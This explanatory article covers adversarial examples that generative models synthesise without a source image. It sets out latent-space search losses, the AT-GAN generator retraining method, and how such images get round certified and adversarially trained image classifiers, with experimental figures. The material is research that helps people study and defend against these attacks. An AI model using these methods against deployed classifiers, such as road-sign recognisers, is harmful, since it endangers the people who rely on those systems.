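# Adversarial examples generated without a source input, in images and in speech

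## What is an adversarial example built from scratch?

An adversarial example is an input that people interpret correctly and a machine-learning model gets wrong, usually because someone made it to fool the model. Most adversarial examples begin as an existing image or recording, which the attacker alters so slightly that people notice little or nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data. An adversarial example built from scratch has no original. The attacker searches the outputs of a generative model, a program trained to produce new images or sounds, for one that people recognise easily and the model under attack misclassifies.

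Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, explain the difference with a stop sign. One attacker adds something to a sign already standing at the roadside. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with black and white stickers shaped to pass for graffiti. A classifier then mistook the sign for a Speed Limit 45 sign in every image from the laboratory tests and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The other attacker replaces the sign with a new one designed to make the classifier get it wrong. The new sign may have a different font or a smaller face, since it does not have to match the old one as long as drivers still recognize it as a stop sign. This second attacker is hypothetical. Song and colleagues ran their experiments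 on digital images of digits and faces.

The sign that receives the stickers is the *source input*, an existing image or recording that the model classifies correctly until the attacker alters it. The *target model* is the classifier or speech recogniser under attack, and the *true label* is the one people give the input, here "stop". In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, as Eykholt and colleagues chose the speed limit. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong answer counts as success. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with *black-box* access knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

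A norm $\|x - x'\|$ measures, as a single number, how much an altered input $x$ differs from the source input $x'$, where both are lists of pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of values that changed. A *norm-bounded perturbation* is a change whose size is at most a fixed limit $\epsilon$. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, each pixel can change by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. The stickers on the stop sign also altered a source input, but they are a looser case, because anyone can see them, and Eykholt and colleagues penalised the size of the perturbation in their optimisation without setting a hard limit on it.

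The main defences also assume an original input. *Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial examples together with their correct labels; Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so with slightly perturbed images from the dataset. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's answer on a given input. Both depend on a distance from an original, which the newly manufactured sign does not have. Standard definitions exclude such a sign. The glossary from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise starts from a small perturbation of a real example, such as a picture of a panda.

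### Song and colleagues' two definitions

To make room for the new sign, Song and colleagues wrote two definitions in the same notation. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images under consideration, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the part of it that looks realistic to people. The function $o$, which they call an oracle, stands for human judgement: it assigns one of $K$ labels to each image in $\mathcal{O}$ and is silent about the rest. The target model $f$ also assigns one of the $K$ labels, but it does so for every image in $\mathcal{I}$, realistic or not. Finally, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of test images drawn from $\mathcal{O}$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Definition 1 gives the set of perturbation-based adversarial examples:

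$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

In words, a realistic image $x$ belongs to the set if some test image $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of it and the labels line up in a particular way. The model labels $x'$ correctly, people give $x$ the same label as $x'$, and the model gives $x$ a different one. The image $x'$ is the source input. Definition 2, for unrestricted adversarial examples, drops it:

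$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

$\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$, because every $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is in $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which is all that Definition 2 requires. The reverse does not hold. If the model misclassifies a realistic image and no correctly classified test image lies within $\epsilon$ of it, that image is in $\mathcal{A}_u$ but not in $\mathcal{A}_p$. The manufactured stop sign would be an example.

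Many images that nobody manufactured also satisfy Definition 2. One of the digit classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked has an accuracy of 98.4% on ordinary images. The other 1.6% are realistic images for which the model's label differs from the one people would give, so they satisfy Definition 2 without any attacker. Definition 1 mostly excludes them, because a misclassified test image fails the condition $f(x') = o(x')$ and cannot serve as its own source. Membership of $\mathcal{A}_u$ is therefore evidence of an error but not of an attack. To judge whether a method does more than find ordinary errors, one would want to know how often it produces such images on demand and how often the same generator produces them without a search.

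*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which defenders submit models that tell birds from bicycles and attackers submit any image they like, including one found by "simple guess-and-check". An attack wins if every human judge agrees on what the image shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. This rule is reasonable for a contest about safety, since a confident mistake is dangerous whatever its origin, but it is less useful for comparing ways of constructing the images.

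Definition 2 places no condition on how an image is made, and later authors have used the term it defines in different ways. *VENOM* (2025) restates the definition and lists rotations, altered textures and fully synthesised images under it. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) uses the term for new inputs generated from scratch, while *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses it for manipulating attributes such as colour, rotation or style. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) describes even Song and colleagues' own images as perturbed, because the search alters the generator's random input.

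In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature, criticised it as imprecise, and proposed a definition that requires a reference image the model had classified correctly. The definition explicitly excludes images like Song and colleagues'. Their study of human judgements covers six attacks, all of which modify real photographs, so its findings about "unrestricted" examples do not carry over to images generated without a source. The narrower term *from-scratch adversarial example* avoids this confusion. It means an input that a generative model synthesises without a source input, and that people interpret correctly but the target model gets wrong.

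### Generators and latent vectors

A source input supplies the true label for an adversarial example. A handwritten 3 with faint grey specks on it is still a 3, so the attacker can reuse the original's label without asking anyone to label the altered image. Without an original, the attacker needs another way to produce an image that people will read as a 3.

A *generator* is a trained model that turns a list of random numbers, called the *latent vector* $z$, into an image or a sound. It usually also takes a label or a text. The label $y$ that the attacker supplies is the *intended label*, and the output is $g(z, y)$. A new $z$ with the same $y$ gives a different picture of the same kind of thing. The latent vector is much shorter than the image. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used 64 numbers for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, and 128 for a colour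 photograph of a church with 12,288 pixel values. A small change to such a compact description tends to thicken a stroke or narrow a building, while a small change to the pixels may only add specks.

The early work relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator does worse. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. A plain GAN offers no control over what the image shows, so Song and colleagues used a variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator also takes a label. An additional classifier learns to predict the labels of real and generated images, and training pushes the generator to make images from which this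 classifier can recover the input label.

Suppose that the generator were perfect, so that it could produce every realistic image and nothing else, and people always read the intended label off the result. Then, as Song and colleagues point out, one could in principle list every unrestricted adversarial example for a model by finding all pairs $z$ and $y$ with

$$f(g(z, y)) \ne y.$$

A real generator can produce an image that doesn't match its intended label, so a target model's answer isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from that label. Given the label "3", the generator may produce an image that people read as an 8, and a target model that answers "8" is then right. Song and colleagues therefore had human annotators label the images that their search produced.

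An adversarial example built from scratch is not a version of any particular image, but the attacker may still need data to make it. Song and colleagues trained their generators on all the available images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed that attackers can get large collections of images.

### Where the search begins

Attacks differ in what the attacker starts with. At one end of the range, the attacker synthesizes an input from scratch, and at the other, the attacker directly changes the pixels of a source input. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents these as different threat models, which are descriptions of what the attacker is allowed to do. Attacks that alter the latent code of a real image fall between the two.

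Zhao and colleagues built an attack of this intermediate kind. Besides a generator $G$ they trained an *inverter* $I$, a network that runs the other way and maps a real image $x$ to a latent vector from which the generator can approximately rebuild it. They then looked for the nearest latent vector whose image changes the classifier's answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$$

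The simpler of their two search procedures samples 5,000 latent vectors close to $I(x)$, turns each into an image and submits it to the classifier. If no classification changes, the procedure widens the search range by 0.01 and tries again. Otherwise, it keeps the vector closest to $I(x)$ among those that changed the classification. This requires only black-box access. In one case, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to make LeNet, a small digit classifier, classify it as a 3.

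The human label $o$ does not appear in that formula. Zhao and colleagues relied on closeness in latent space and checks by human evaluators to support the claim that the picture still shows what it showed before. This claim is often plausible for digits but more doubtful for photographs of churches and towers. They mention that one of the changes that moved the classifier from "church" to "tower" turned a tree into a tower, in which case "tower" is arguably a correct label.

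Another drawback of inversion is that the rebuilt image differs somewhat from the original even before the attack begins. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* lists these reconstruction errors among the weaknesses of an earlier method. The approach is still in use, however. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, optimises an image's representation inside a pretrained autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it.

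A from-scratch attack does not use the inverter. The attacker picks an intended label, draws a random latent vector and searches for a vector whose generated image the target model misclassifies. Song and colleagues keep their search near the random draw, so in a sense this attack also has a starting image, but the generator made that image, and nobody had photographed or labelled it beforehand. The search itself may look much the same as in the intermediate case. The two attacks differ in where the first vector comes from and, more importantly, in the attacker's grounds for saying what the final image shows.

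### Fooling images

An image can have no source input, cause a classifier to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and still not be an adversarial example under either definition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images by artificial evolution. They started with random pixel values, mutated them, and kept the images that received the highest confidence for some class. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier identified images that look like static as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

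A classifier for the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was more resistant. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Some of these patterns contain a feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", but a person who had not seen the label would not guess it.

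Nguyen and colleagues call these *fooling images*. In Song and colleagues' notation, they belong to $\mathcal{I}$, so the model $f$ returns an answer, but they lie outside $\mathcal{O}$, so there is no human label that the answer could contradict. The way an image is made does not determine whether it lies in $\mathcal{O}$. An earlier website used the same pattern encoding and let visitors choose which pictures to breed, and both people and the ImageNet classifier could recognise some of the resulting pictures.

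## How does searching a generator's latent space produce one?

Song and colleagues make an adversarial example from scratch in two stages. First they train a generator on ordinary images, without using the target model. Then they keep the generator and the intended label fixed and adjust only the latent vector until the target model misclassifies the generated image.

The experiments date from 2018 and use small pictures. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains colour images of house numbers from Google Street View, 32 by 32 pixels. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the researchers sorted into female and male. They chose digits and gender because crowd workers can label such images with little ambiguity, and they avoided even CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. High scores on these tasks don't show that the method would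 have worked on harder ones.

### Training the generator

Song and colleagues' AC-GAN judges realism with a *critic* $d(x)$, which returns an unrestricted number instead of a probability that the image is real. Training raises this number for real images and lowers it for generated ones. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, which makes training more stable. In the standard design, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes, the auxiliary classifier is a second output of the discriminator. Its confidence that image $x$ has label $y$ is $c(y \mid x)$. The generator's training objective is then

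$$\min_{g}\; -\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\, d(g(z,y)) + \log c(y \mid g(z,y)) \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random latent vectors and labels. The first term rewards images that the critic scores as real, and the second rewards images from which the auxiliary classifier can recover the label. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the logarithm. This must be a slip, since it would reward images whose label the auxiliary classifier cannot recover.) Each number in $z$ comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

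For the digits, Song and colleagues adapted a generator from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that takes a latent vector of 128 numbers. Their list of changes doesn't mention the vector's length. The attacker also had more data than the defender on SVHN, where the generator was trained on all 630,420 available images and the classifier under attack on the 73,257 in the training set.

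### The search and its loss

Suppose that the attacker wants an image that people read as a 3 and the target model reads as an 8. The intended label is $y = 3$ and the desired wrong answer is $t = 8$. The attacker draws a random latent vector $z^0$, which the generator would normally turn into an unremarkable 3. Starting from $z = z^0$, the search then changes $z$ in small steps so as to reduce a loss with three parts:

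$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(t \mid g(z,y))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

Here $f(t \mid x)$ is the target model's confidence in the answer $t$, $m$ is the length of the latent vector, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the attacker sets. The constant $\epsilon$ now limits movement in latent space, not the size of a change to the pixels.

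$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target model becomes more confident that the image is an 8. Without this term, the search would not favor images that the target model misclassifies, and the result would be an ordinary generated 3.

$\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the search near its random starting point. Each latent number can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search might converge to the same image for a given class wherever it began. One image may be enough for an attacker, but an experiment that counted the same image a thousand times would be little evidence about the classifier. Without the term, $z$ could also drift to values that were rare in the generator's training, where its images are likely to be poor, though Song and colleagues do not discuss this.

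The limit is soft, so the search can exceed it, but doing so raises the loss. In the attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network, $\lambda_1$ was 50, so with 128 latent numbers, moving one of them a full unit past the free zone adds $50/128 \approx 0.39$ to the loss. Raising the target model's confidence in the wrong answer from 1% to 50% lowers the loss by about 3.9, which is enough to offset moving ten latent numbers a full unit too far.

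$\mathcal{L}_2$ rises when the auxiliary classifier no longer recognises a 3. Without this term, the search could make the target model answer "8" by drawing an actual 8, and only the generator's training and the limit on movement would work against that. The term helps only to the extent that the auxiliary classifier and the target model make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesise that they do, but both are neural networks trained on overlapping data, so an image that misleads one might well mislead the other.

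They used the third term on only two of the three datasets. Their table of settings gives $\lambda_2 = 100$ for SVHN and CelebA but $\lambda_2 = 0$ for every MNIST run, including the attacks on certified defences. The MNIST results therefore show that the search can work with only the other two terms. But no dataset has runs both with and without $\mathcal{L}_2$, so the results do not show how much it contributes on SVHN and CelebA.

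At each step, the search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves $z$ the opposite way. The gradient is computed backwards through the target model to the pixels, then through the generator to the latent vector, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target model. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a search that does not use gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposes latent vectors, a conditional GAN turns them into images, and the classifiers' outputs determine how good each candidate is.

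After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment, Song and colleagues' procedure checks the target model's prediction. If the prediction is the desired wrong label, the search returns the image. Otherwise it draws a new $z^0$ and starts again, repeating until it succeeds. Every returned image therefore misleads the target model, but people must still check whether it shows the intended label. For the certified defences, the attack was untargeted, so any prediction other than $y$ counted as success, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ became $-\max_{k \ne y} \log f(k \mid g(z,y))$.

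The attack success rate is the share of returned images to which people gave the intended label. It excludes discarded attempts, and the paper does not report how many there were. The rate could have been just as high if only one starting point in a hundred had produced a returned image.

### Adding noise to the generated image

A generator cannot produce every possible image, and the mistakes of a classifier may lie just outside its range. Song and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the attack, which adds a small amount of noise to the generator's output and searches for the noise and the latent vector together:

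$$g(z, \tau, y) = g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

The variable $\tau$ has one entry for each pixel value. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, however large $\tau$ becomes. The loss has the same three parts, but is computed on the noisy image instead of the clean one.

The limit on the noise was 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA but 0.3 on MNIST, which is almost a third of the range from black to white. The noise is meant to be small enough to leave the image indistinguishable from the clean version, which is doubtful at 0.3. More plausibly, the digit stays legible. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 on MNIST and noted that people can read such images easily, because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink.

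The ordinary perturbation-based attack turns out to be a special case of the noisy version. Replace the trained generator with a numbered list of the test images that have label $y$. The latent "vector" is now a single whole number, and $g(z,y)$ is the $z$-th image on the list. Draw $z^0$ at random, which amounts to picking a test image. Let $\lambda_1$ grow without limit, so that moving to another number on the list costs too much and $z$ stays at $z^0$. Set $\lambda_2 = 0$. The only thing left to adjust is the noise, and the problem becomes

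$$\min_{\tau}\; -\log f\big(t \mid x' + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the chosen test image. This is close to the objective of the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes all pixels in one step, and of *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many steps and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. In this construction the source input is the output of a generator that can only repeat pictures from its list. The two kinds of attack thus belong to one family, in which the latent vector and the pixels may each have more or less freedom to move.

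### Attacking networks with certificates

In 2018 the most impressive defences against perturbations came with proofs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer. For each test digit, they calculated an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the right class's score if every pixel changed by at most 0.1. If this bound is below zero for every wrong class, no such change can cause an error. Their network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35%.

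In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) obtained a much lower ceiling with a deeper network. They enclosed all the final-layer outputs that a permitted change could produce in a larger region that is easier to search. If the right class scores highest everywhere in the larger region, it also scores highest everywhere in the smaller one. Their network's error rate was 1.80% on unaltered test digits and 4.11% under PGD, and the proven ceiling was 5.82%.

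Song and colleagues attacked both networks with the noise-free version of their search. They made 1,000 images for each intended digit, 10,000 per network, and showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers chose a digit or "N/A", and the majority decided the true label. That label matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made to attack Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 88.8% of those made to attack Wong and Kolter's.

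The success rate for the digit 1 was far below average. Of the images intended as a 1, 48.3% counted as successes against the first network and 57.3% against the second. The figures for 7 were 80.8% and 81.4%, and those for all other digits were between 85.7% and 96.8%. This may be because a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it enough to mislead a classifier while keeping it a 1. These runs also omitted the third term of the loss, which is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

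The paper's table puts 88.8% beside 5.8%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they are shares of different things. The 5.8% is an upper limit on a share of all the test digits, including those on which an attack fails. The 88.8% is a share of only the images that the search returned after discarding its failures.

More importantly, the attack did not break either certificate, and Song and colleagues say as much. Wong and Kolter's guarantee has the following form. If a certain computed quantity is positive for an image $x$ with true label $y^*$, then no $\tilde{x}$ exists such that

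$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\tilde{x}) \ne y^*.$$

The guarantee covers only images close to a particular labelled image. A newly generated 3 will almost never be within 0.1 of a test digit in every pixel, because moving a stroke sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white. So the classifier can misclassify the new 3 without violating the guarantee.

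Running the same calculation on the generated image would not help either. It could at most show that all the image's close neighbours receive the same answer, and Wong and Kolter observed that a stable answer can still be wrong. They also wrote that researchers would have to characterise attacks beyond simple norm bounds, such as manufactured glasses and rotated images.

### Can people spot the generated image?

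An attacker could also try to defeat a certified network with the old method by using a limit larger than the certificate covers. Song and colleagues tested this by increasing the limit for a 100-step PGD attack until its success rate was close to that of the latent search. This took a limit of 0.31 against the network of Raghunathan and colleagues (86.0% success) and 0.2 against Wong and Kolter's (83.5%). Song and colleagues then paired each adversarial image with a random one from the dataset and asked annotators which was synthetic; annotators who guessed would be right half the time.

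Against the first network, annotators picked out the PGD image in 92.9% of pairs and the generated image in 76.8%. Against the second, they did so in 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits were less conspicuous than the heavily perturbed ones, especially in the first comparison, but annotators still usually picked them out. If annotators guessed at random when they could not tell the difference, they recognised about 54% of the generated images in the first comparison and about 86% of the perturbed ones.

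How much this matters depends on the attack. The manufactured stop sign only has to be legible as a stop sign, so it would succeed even if drivers noticed that it looked odd. If someone were inspecting the images for tampering, detection at this rate would be a serious handicap. The comparison involved only noise-free images, so it doesn't show how conspicuous the MNIST digits with noise of up to 0.3 were, though PGD images with a nearly identical limit were the easiest of all to spot.

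### Attacking adversarially trained networks

The other leading defence was adversarial training. For MNIST, Song and colleagues used a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. For SVHN and CelebA, they trained deeper ResNet networks in a similar way. These attacks were targeted, with 100 images for each pair of intended label and desired wrong answer. Crowd workers again supplied the true labels.

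| Target model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of PGD | Success of the latent search | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column mainly shows how well each network resists the attack it was trained against. Song and colleagues caution that it isn't directly comparable with the other two columns, since PGD was untargeted and limited to small changes. The training had clearly worked on MNIST and CelebA. The SVHN network was weaker, since PGD already succeeded against it more than half the time.

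On all three datasets, a network can learn to withstand small perturbations, to varying degrees, and still misclassify new images of the same classes. Adding noise had no consistent effect. It raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points on SVHN, left it unchanged on MNIST, and lowered it by 4.4 points on CelebA. The CelebA drop could be chance, because two classes give only two pairs and about 200 images, so 4.4 points is about nine faces.

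### Do the images mislead other networks?

Song and colleagues tested their adversarial images for *transfer*, which is success against models other than the target. They took the MNIST images they had made against the adversarially trained Madry network, kept those that people labeled as intended, and tested them on five other classifiers. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, so lower accuracy means more successful transfer.

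| Classifier | Ordinary images | Generated images | Generated images with noise up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, adversarially trained (the target) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
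| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The zeros in the first row are true by construction. In the other rows, the noise-free images transferred poorly to the three uncertified networks, which still classified 92.7% to 95.1% of them correctly. The two certified networks classified fewer correctly, but the one by Raghunathan and colleagues was also the least accurate to begin with.

For an attacker without access to the target model, this is a modest result. It is more useful as evidence about what the search finds. Most of the other networks did not fail on these images, so the mistakes are largely peculiar to the network that the search targeted. This suggests that the search does more than collect the generator's occasional badly written digits, which any classifier would get wrong. Song and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to *covariate shift*, which means that a classifier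 receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. Generated digits are such inputs, but if that alone explained the mistakes, the other networks should have failed too. The paper does not give the target network's error rate on digits generated without a search, which would have been a more direct test.

Adding noise improved transfer against four of the five networks. The largest effect was on Wong and Kolter's network, whose accuracy fell by 35.2 points. This does not contradict their certificate either, because the noise limit was three times the size the certificate covers and the noise was added to generated digits. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from combining the two methods, because noise of this size might transfer equally well from ordinary test images, and the experiment did not compare the two.

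### Why a small movement is enough

It may seem surprising that a good classifier's answer can change when the latent vector has barely moved. Song and colleagues explain this by adapting an argument that Goodfellow and colleagues had made about pixels. Take a classifier with two classes that computes a score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values plus a constant, and chooses the class according to whether the score is positive. Now change every pixel by $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the contributions have the same sign, so they add up:

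$$s(x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)) - s(x) = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, n\, \bar{w}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the mean absolute weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels.

For the latent search, the relevant score is that of the generated image, considered as a function of $z$. Suppose that this is roughly linear as well, so that $s(g(z,y)) \approx w_g^\top z + b_g$. The same reasoning then applies to the $m$ latent numbers:

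$$s(g(z^0 + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w_g), y)) - s(g(z^0, y)) \approx \epsilon\, m\, \bar{w}_g$$

With 128 latent numbers, a step of 0.1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.5, the score moves by $0.1 \times 128 \times 0.5 = 6.4$. Reversing every step moves it by the same amount in the other direction. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, an image with a score of 3 starts with about 95% confidence in the right class. Lowering the score by 6.4 brings it to $-3.4$ and reduces that confidence to about 3%.

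Song and colleagues write the change as $\epsilon \cdot m$, which would give 12.8 here, but this is correct only if the weights have an average size of one. Goodfellow and colleagues included the average size in their version. It matters because if the weights are small, the score changes little even when the latent vector is long.

The direction of the step matters just as much. If each of the 128 numbers moved up or down by 0.1 at random, their contributions would tend to cancel, and the average change would be zero. With all weights of size 0.5, a typical change would be about $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 0.57$, an eleventh of the change from the coordinated step. This is why a classifier can correctly classify nearly all the images that a generator produces at random and still misclassify an image close to almost any one of them.

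Each number in a latent vector influences many pixels at once, so the effect need not be weaker than it is for pixels, even though a latent vector is much shorter than an image. If $J$ is the matrix that records how much each pixel changes per unit change in each latent number, then $w_g = J^\top w$, and each latent weight combines the effects of all the pixels that its number controls. These weights can be large, though the paper does not measure them.

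The experimental settings suggest that the weights would have to be large, or that the search often went beyond its free zone. On SVHN, $\epsilon$ was 0.01. With 128 latent numbers and a mean weight of 0.5, a step of that size would move the score by only 0.64. For one of the two directions on CelebA, $\epsilon$ was only 0.001. The linear argument helps explain why the search can succeed, but it does not predict how far the search must go for a given network.

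It also assumes an ideal generator, which produces a recognisable image of class $y$ for every $z$. Song and colleagues analyse imperfect generators separately, under assumptions they describe as relatively strong. In their experiments, they left it to the crowd workers to decide whether an image showed class $y$.

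## Can a generator be trained to produce them directly?

Song and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and search for a new latent vector for each image. An attacker could instead change the generator until almost any random latent vector produces an image that the target model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues proposed this in April 2019 as AT-GAN, short for "Adversarial Transferring on Generative Adversarial Nets", and revised the paper in February 2020. "Transferring" here means converting an ordinary generator into an adversarial one, not whether an image also misleads other models.

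Before AT-GAN, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues had trained a network to generate attacks. Their AdvGAN, published in 2018, takes a real image and returns a perturbation to add to it, so each result still has a source input, whereas AT-GAN takes only a random vector and a label.

### Retraining a copy of the generator

The first stage is ordinary GAN training and does not yet involve the target model. Wang and colleagues used an AC-GAN in the first version of the paper and a Wasserstein variant of it, similar to Song and colleagues' generator, in the revision. They note that other kinds of GAN would also work.

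In the second stage, they copy the trained generator. The original, $G_o$, stays fixed, and training adjusts the weights of the copy, $G_a$, which starts out identical. Both receive the same latent vector $z$ and intended label $y$. The original's image serves as a reference, and the copy's image goes to the target model $f$. Suppose again that the attacker wants images that people read as a 3 and the target model reads as an 8. The copy should then stay as close as possible to the 3 that the original draws, while the target model answers "8". Two losses express these aims:

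$$L_a = -\log f(t \mid G_a(z,y))$$

$$L_d = \|\,G_o(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\,\|_2$$

The attack loss $L_a$ is the same quantity as $\mathcal{L}_0$ in the latent search, although the paper's formula for it uses a function that converts the wrong answer $t$ back into the intended label. But training now changes the generator's weights, which all its images share, instead of the latent vector of one image.

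The distance loss $L_d$ measures how far the copy's image is from the reference with random noise $\rho$ added. In the first version's MNIST experiments, the noise could change 200 of the 784 pixels, each by up to half the range from black to white. Wang and colleagues say that the noise smooths the adversarial images. They also say that these images differ from the references mainly in the background, as one would expect if the copy learns to imitate a noisy picture.

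Training minimises the weighted sum

$$L = \alpha L_d + \beta L_a,$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ as the default. These weights leave considerable room for change. Raising the target model's confidence in the wrong answer from 1% to 50% again lowers the loss by about 3.9, enough to pay for an extra distance of almost 2. Four pixels that switch from black to white add up to a distance of 2 on their own, as does a shift of about 0.07 in every pixel.

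The second stage uses neither the discriminator nor the auxiliary classifier. Only closeness to the reference keeps the image a recognisable 3, and that helps only if the reference was a recognisable 3.

### The cost of a search and the cost of training

The attacker needs access to the target model while training the generator but not when using it to produce images, so Wang and colleagues call this a *semi-white-box* attack.

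Each image then takes one pass through the generator. In the revised paper, AT-GAN produced 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least 2.5 minutes, or at least 750 times as long. Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of passes each method needs. Each step of the search takes four passes, one forwards and one backwards through both the generator and the target model. Wang and colleagues gave the search 200 steps, so each image took 800 passes.

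The 0.2 seconds do not include retraining, which is listed in the settings as 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CelebA. Searching takes 0.15 seconds per image and so yields 24,000 images in an hour. If retraining took an hour, an attacker who wanted fewer images would finish sooner by searching. The replacement stop sign needs only one good image, so training a generator for it would be wasteful.

Wang and colleagues suggest using a generator to supply defenders with large numbers of adversarial examples for training. But the target model changes as it learns, so the generator would also need repeated retraining, which would increase the computation per image.

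### Success rates without human labels

The revised paper's main comparison uses Model A, a convolutional network with about 3.4 million parameters that was adversarially trained on PGD examples. The network misclassified 91.4% of AT-GAN's MNIST images, 84.6% of those from Song and colleagues' search, and 5.9% of those from PGD.

Wang and colleagues did not ask people what the images showed. They counted an image as a success if the target model's answer differed from the intended label or, in a targeted attack, matched the desired wrong answer. A digit drawn so badly that it looked like another could count even if the network read it correctly. The 84.6% for the latent search therefore measures something different from the 85.2% that Song and colleagues reported against the Madry network, which is the share of returned images that people read as intended.

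This omission affects PGD least because PGD starts from labelled test digits, which usually stay legible. The comparison may therefore make the two methods that use a generator look better than they are.

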